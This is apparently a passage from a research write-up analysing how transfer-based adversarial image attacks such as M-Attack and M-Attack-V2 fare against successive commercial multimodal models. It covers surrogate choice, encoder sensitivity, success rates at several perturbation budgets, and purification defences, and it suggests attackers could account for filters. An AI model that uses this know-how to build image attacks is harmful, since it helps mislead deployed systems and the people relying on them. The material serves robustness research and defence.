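| Some convergence, half the sensitivity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Strong convergence, half the sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Perfect alignment, a quarter of the sensitivity | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If sensitivity halves, the cosine has to double to keep the attack as effective. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, a target whose sensitivity falls below 0.3 of its starting value will be harder to attack than before, however similar it becomes to the surrogate.

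### Attacks that don't transfer today

Convergence might also allow new kinds of attack to transfer. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on a model's internal representation transfer only between models whose representations line up geometrically. If frontier models' representations came to line up this way, image jailbreaks that now work only on the model they target might also work on others.

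But researchers have measured convergence with neighbour scores and CKA, which can be high for two models whose coordinates don't match. Internal attacks could even become less likely to transfer as models grow. In Gupta and colleagues' calculation for randomly rotated networks, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 reduces the average share of an attack's strength that survives from 2.5% to 1.2%. Wider models would therefore need something else to align their coordinates, such as descent from the same open model. Developers who train their own encoders and connectors have no obvious reason to arrive at the same coordinates.

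### Small and large surrogates against one family of encoders

While choosing surrogates for M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues scored attacks on targets that included three DINOv2 encoders, with about 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. All three use 14-pixel patches, so size is the main difference between them. A higher score means that the attack moved the target's output closer to the chosen image.

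| Surrogate | DINOv2-Small | DINOv2-Base | DINOv2-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/16 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| LAION B/16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| LAION B/32 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI L/14 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| LAION, 14-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The four smallest surrogates, each with just under 90 million parameters, did worse as the target grew. Their average score fell from 0.23 on the small DINOv2 encoder to 0.12 on the large one. The scores of the two larger CLIP encoders changed little. BLIP-2's encoder, which has about a billion parameters, did better on larger targets.

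The alignment between surrogate and target probably also changed, because differences between the targets alone don't easily explain this pattern. The typical similarity between unrelated images varies by encoder, and the large DINOv2 encoder may be less sensitive than the small one. Either difference should shift all the surrogates' scores in the same direction, but BLIP-2's scores rose while those of the small CLIP encoders fell. This fits the expectation that large encoders resemble other large encoders more than they resemble small ones.

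Patch size could instead explain the pattern. The three larger surrogates have 14-pixel patches, like the targets, while the four small ones have 16- or 32-pixel patches. A large target may depend more on fine detail within its own patches. The pattern also rests on small differences and on a single surrogate whose scores rose steadily.

A small surrogate can still work well against a larger encoder from its own family. Attacks from DINOv2-Small scored 0.38 on DINOv2-Large, while attacks in the other direction scored 0.12. DINOv2-Small was trained to imitate the largest DINOv2 model, so a public encoder trained to imitate a commercial one might be a far better surrogate than expected for its size.

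### Encoder size and sensitivity

Researchers need to attack encoders directly to find out whether larger ones are less sensitive, because the success of transferred attacks also depends on alignment. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy did this with encoders trained without labels. They froze each encoder, added a simple classifier, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet under a range of attacks. Some attacks computed a new change for each image, while others applied the same change to all images.

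The table shows what share of its normal accuracy each model lost. The small Vision Transformer is about the size of the ResNet-50, and the base version has about four times as many parameters. MoCo v3, like DINO, is a method for training encoders on images alone.

| Training method | ResNet-50 | Small Vision Transformer | Base Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 46% | 61% | 51% |
| DINO | 55% | – | 42% |

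The larger of the two MoCo v3 transformers lost less accuracy, but the ResNet-50 lost less than either, despite having only a quarter of the larger transformer's parameters. With DINO, the transformer did better than the ResNet-50. The small and base versions of DINOv2 were not consistently robust or fragile.

Changes in training had a larger effect than the fourfold difference in size. Three successive versions of MoCo, all with a ResNet-50, lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to extra layers used during training, though the versions also differ in other ways. Longer training had little effect on resistance to image-specific attacks but slightly improved resistance to universal ones.

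These results only weakly support the idea that larger encoders are less sensitive, because they include just one comparison of two sizes with the same design and training method, and both encoders are far smaller than the 6-billion-parameter encoder in the largest InternVL3.5 models. A smaller loss of accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gradient, because the larger encoder may react just as strongly but start further from the point where its answer changes.

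Further training can also change how sensitive an encoder is. Çağatan and colleagues compared how vulnerable the ResNet-50 models were on ImageNet and after fine-tuning on other classification tasks. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.12 for image-specific attacks but 0.88 for universal attacks. Many multimodal models contain encoders that their developers trained further, so the robustness of the public encoders may not predict the robustness of these modified versions well. The later parts of a model also matter. When the same encoders were the first stage of systems that outline objects, all of them lost 73–78% of their performance under attack, and the differences between training methods largely disappeared.

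### A larger language model with the same kind of encoder

A larger multimodal model does not always have a larger vision encoder. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* reports that the family's default encoder has about 400 million parameters and that only the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter models use a smaller one, so the 8B and 32B versions started with the same encoder. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, M-Attack succeeded on 59.6% of images against the 8B version and 52.6% against the 32B version. Because the two versions started with the same encoder, this difference is not evidence that larger encoders are harder to attack.

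The larger model was also harder to mislead with the three other main attacks, by 3 to 8 percentage points, so the gap still needs an explanation. Further training alongside different language models may have changed the two copies of the encoder in different ways. The larger language model may also describe images differently, which can change the judge's scores even if the encoder's output stays the same.

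Anthropic's models show a small difference in the opposite direction. M-Attack succeeded on 49.2% of images against Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lower-tier model. Yuan and colleagues' own method also did slightly better on Opus, with 76.8% compared with 72.9%. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the encoders, so neither comparison is evidence about encoder size.

### Successive commercial models under M-Attack

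In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Zhao and colleagues have since tested M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on several generations of commercial models. The first version of their paper, dated February 2026, covers models up to GPT-5, and the current revision adds models from autumn 2026. All the figures in the table are for a perturbation budget of 16/255, 100 image pairs and the looser success cut-off of 0.3.

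| Developer | Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 | 37% | 67% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

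The ranking of developers by how easily their models are misled has almost reversed. Among the older models, M-Attack worked best on OpenAI's and worst on Anthropic's. Among the newer ones, GPT-6 Astra is by far the hardest to mislead, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 is much easier to mislead than either earlier Claude model. The results for Google's models changed little. Yuan and colleagues' attack success rates at the same cut-off, 55% on GPT-5.4 and 81% on Claude Opus 4.6, are consistent with this reversal.

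Success rates didn't move in the same direction for every developer, which they should have done if growth and convergence were the main influences on transfer. Decisions specific to each developer therefore probably matter more. These could include a change of encoder, patch size or image resolution, or a defence against altered images. The developers disclose none of these for the models in the table, nor do they disclose whether the encoders grew.

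The exact figures are less reliable than the contrast. Zhao and colleagues changed the judge and the way they sampled answers between the two versions, so part of OpenAI's decline could come from the new procedure. The new procedure can't easily explain the whole decline, because it gave high success rates on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

An attack's success rate also depends on which images are used. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on 1,000 image pairs, M-Attack's success rate fell from 40% to 28% on GPT-6 Astra and from 88% to 72% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but rose from 24% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 67% of the time with ordinary photographs, 73% with aerial images and 83% with chest X-rays. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two papers may therefore come from the images they used rather than the models.

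Results are also hard to compare between papers because the same name can refer to different attacks. M-Attack-V2 normally uses extra images similar to the chosen image, but Yuan and colleagues switched this feature off to treat all the methods alike. Their rates for M-Attack-V2 also use the stricter cut-off of 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues tested different generations of some models on the same image pairs and with the same judge. M-Attack's success rate fell from 42.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 26.8% on Gemini 3 Flash, and the rates for the three newer attacks fell by 16 to 19 points. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the four rates fell by only 1 to 4 points. These attacks compute the altered images without using the target model, so a weaker attack can't explain Gemini's decline. Either the newer Gemini model was harder to mislead or it described the images in a way that the judge scored lower.

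### How much larger the changes need to be

Success rates at several budgets give a better idea of how much a target has changed than a single rate does. Suppose that the target changes its description once the attacker's score has risen by a margin *m*. With ∇*G* as the target's input gradient and θ as its angle to the surrogate's, the budget needed is approximately

$$\epsilon=\frac{m}{\|\nabla G\|\cos\theta}$$

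If an attack needs twice the budget to reach the same success rate on a newer model, the target's sensitivity times the cosine has roughly halved relative to the margin. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 at three budgets, and the table gives their success rates in that order.

| Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26%, 58% | 82%, 93% | 95%, 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24%, 57% | 75%, 98% | 95%, 100% |
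| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15%, 38% | 48%, 77% | 83%, 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9%, 20% | 47%, 69% | 88%, 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4%, 13% | 23%, 44% | 40%, 68% |
| Claude 3.7 | 1%, 2% | 9%, 22% | 37%, 67% |

(M-Attack-V2's rate on GPT-6 Astra at 16/255 is 68% in these tests and 60% in the main comparison, a difference that the paper doesn't explain.)

M-Attack did about as well on GPT-6 Astra at 8/255 as on GPT-4o at 4/255. M-Attack-V2 would need a budget of around 12/255 on Astra to match its 58% on GPT-4o at 4/255. Astra therefore seems to require changes two to three times as large, which would make sensitivity times cosine, relative to the margin, a third to a half of its value for GPT-4o. This estimate is rough because the rule holds best for small changes and the judges differed.

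The success rates alone can't show whether the encoders converged or diverged, because several explanations would produce the same result. Suppose the cosine between the surrogates' combined gradient and GPT-4o's was 0.3, and the margin hasn't changed. If the cosine also stayed the same, Astra's sensitivity could be between a third and a half of GPT-4o's. If the sensitivity stayed the same, the cosine could have fallen to between 0.10 and 0.15. The encoders could even have converged, raising the cosine to 0.4, if Astra's sensitivity is between about a quarter and three-eighths of GPT-4o's.

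The other rows are also evidence against a general trend. Grok 4.7 was about as easy to mislead as GPT-4o at every budget. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than Claude 3.7 and came out a year and a half after that model's early 2025 release, but it was easier to mislead at the two smaller budgets and about equally hard at 16/255.

Attackers could compensate for a less sensitive target by altering images more, but people would notice more of the altered images. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, participants who knew that some images were altered identified 27% of those with a perturbation size of 8/255 and 42% of those at 16/255. They wrongly flagged 7% and 2% of the unaltered images, respectively.

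### A weaker attack or a more robust target

A low success rate may mean that the target is robust, or only that the attack is poorly matched to it. A poor match seems to largely explain Claude 3.7's low rate, since the model resisted attacks made using surrogates with 14-pixel patches but not those made using surrogates with 32-pixel patches.

The choice of surrogates also seems to explain most of M-Attack-V2's improvement over M-Attack on Claude 3.7, where the success rate rose from 37% to 67%. When Zhao and colleagues removed the two main changes to the method but kept the new surrogates, which include a second encoder with 32-pixel patches, the attack still succeeded 62% of the time. The attackers had found surrogates that suited the model better, and the model itself had not become less robust between the two tests.

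GPT-6 Astra's resistance also depends partly on which attack researchers used. An earlier method, MPCAttack, succeeded on 48% of images using three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the small InternVL3 model as surrogates. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 74% with the same surrogates. The gains on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were similar, at 24 and 32 percentage points. Each rate is only a lower limit on how often some attack of the same size could succeed.

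The 74% is still below the 99% that M-Attack-V2 achieved on GPT-4o with fewer kinds of surrogate, so Astra is probably harder than GPT-4o to mislead with the public encoders that attackers now use. This resistance may not come from Astra's vision encoder, though, because OpenAI could be processing images before they reach the encoder.

Such processing can have a large effect. In a test on GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues applied diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it, along with some of the attacker's changes. A light version reduced M-Attack's success from 95% to 43% and M-Attack-V2's from 99% to 72%. The reduced rates are close to those on GPT-6 Astra without any added purification. A much heavier version reduced both below 10% but practically redrew the image. Nothing suggests that OpenAI purifies images in this way, but an unchanged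 encoder behind a light filter could produce much the same decline. Attackers might partly restore their success rate by accounting for the filter when they compute the attack.

OpenAI and the other developers could tell these explanations apart, because they can compute attacks directly on their own models. A direct attack would show the target's sensitivity, and comparing it with a transferred attack of the same size would give the cosine, at least for small changes. If developers measured both for successive encoders, with image processing switched off, they could tell whether the encoders were becoming more similar to the public ones or less sensitive. The difference matters because a target protected only because it differs from today's surrogates could become vulnerable as soon as someone released a closer match.
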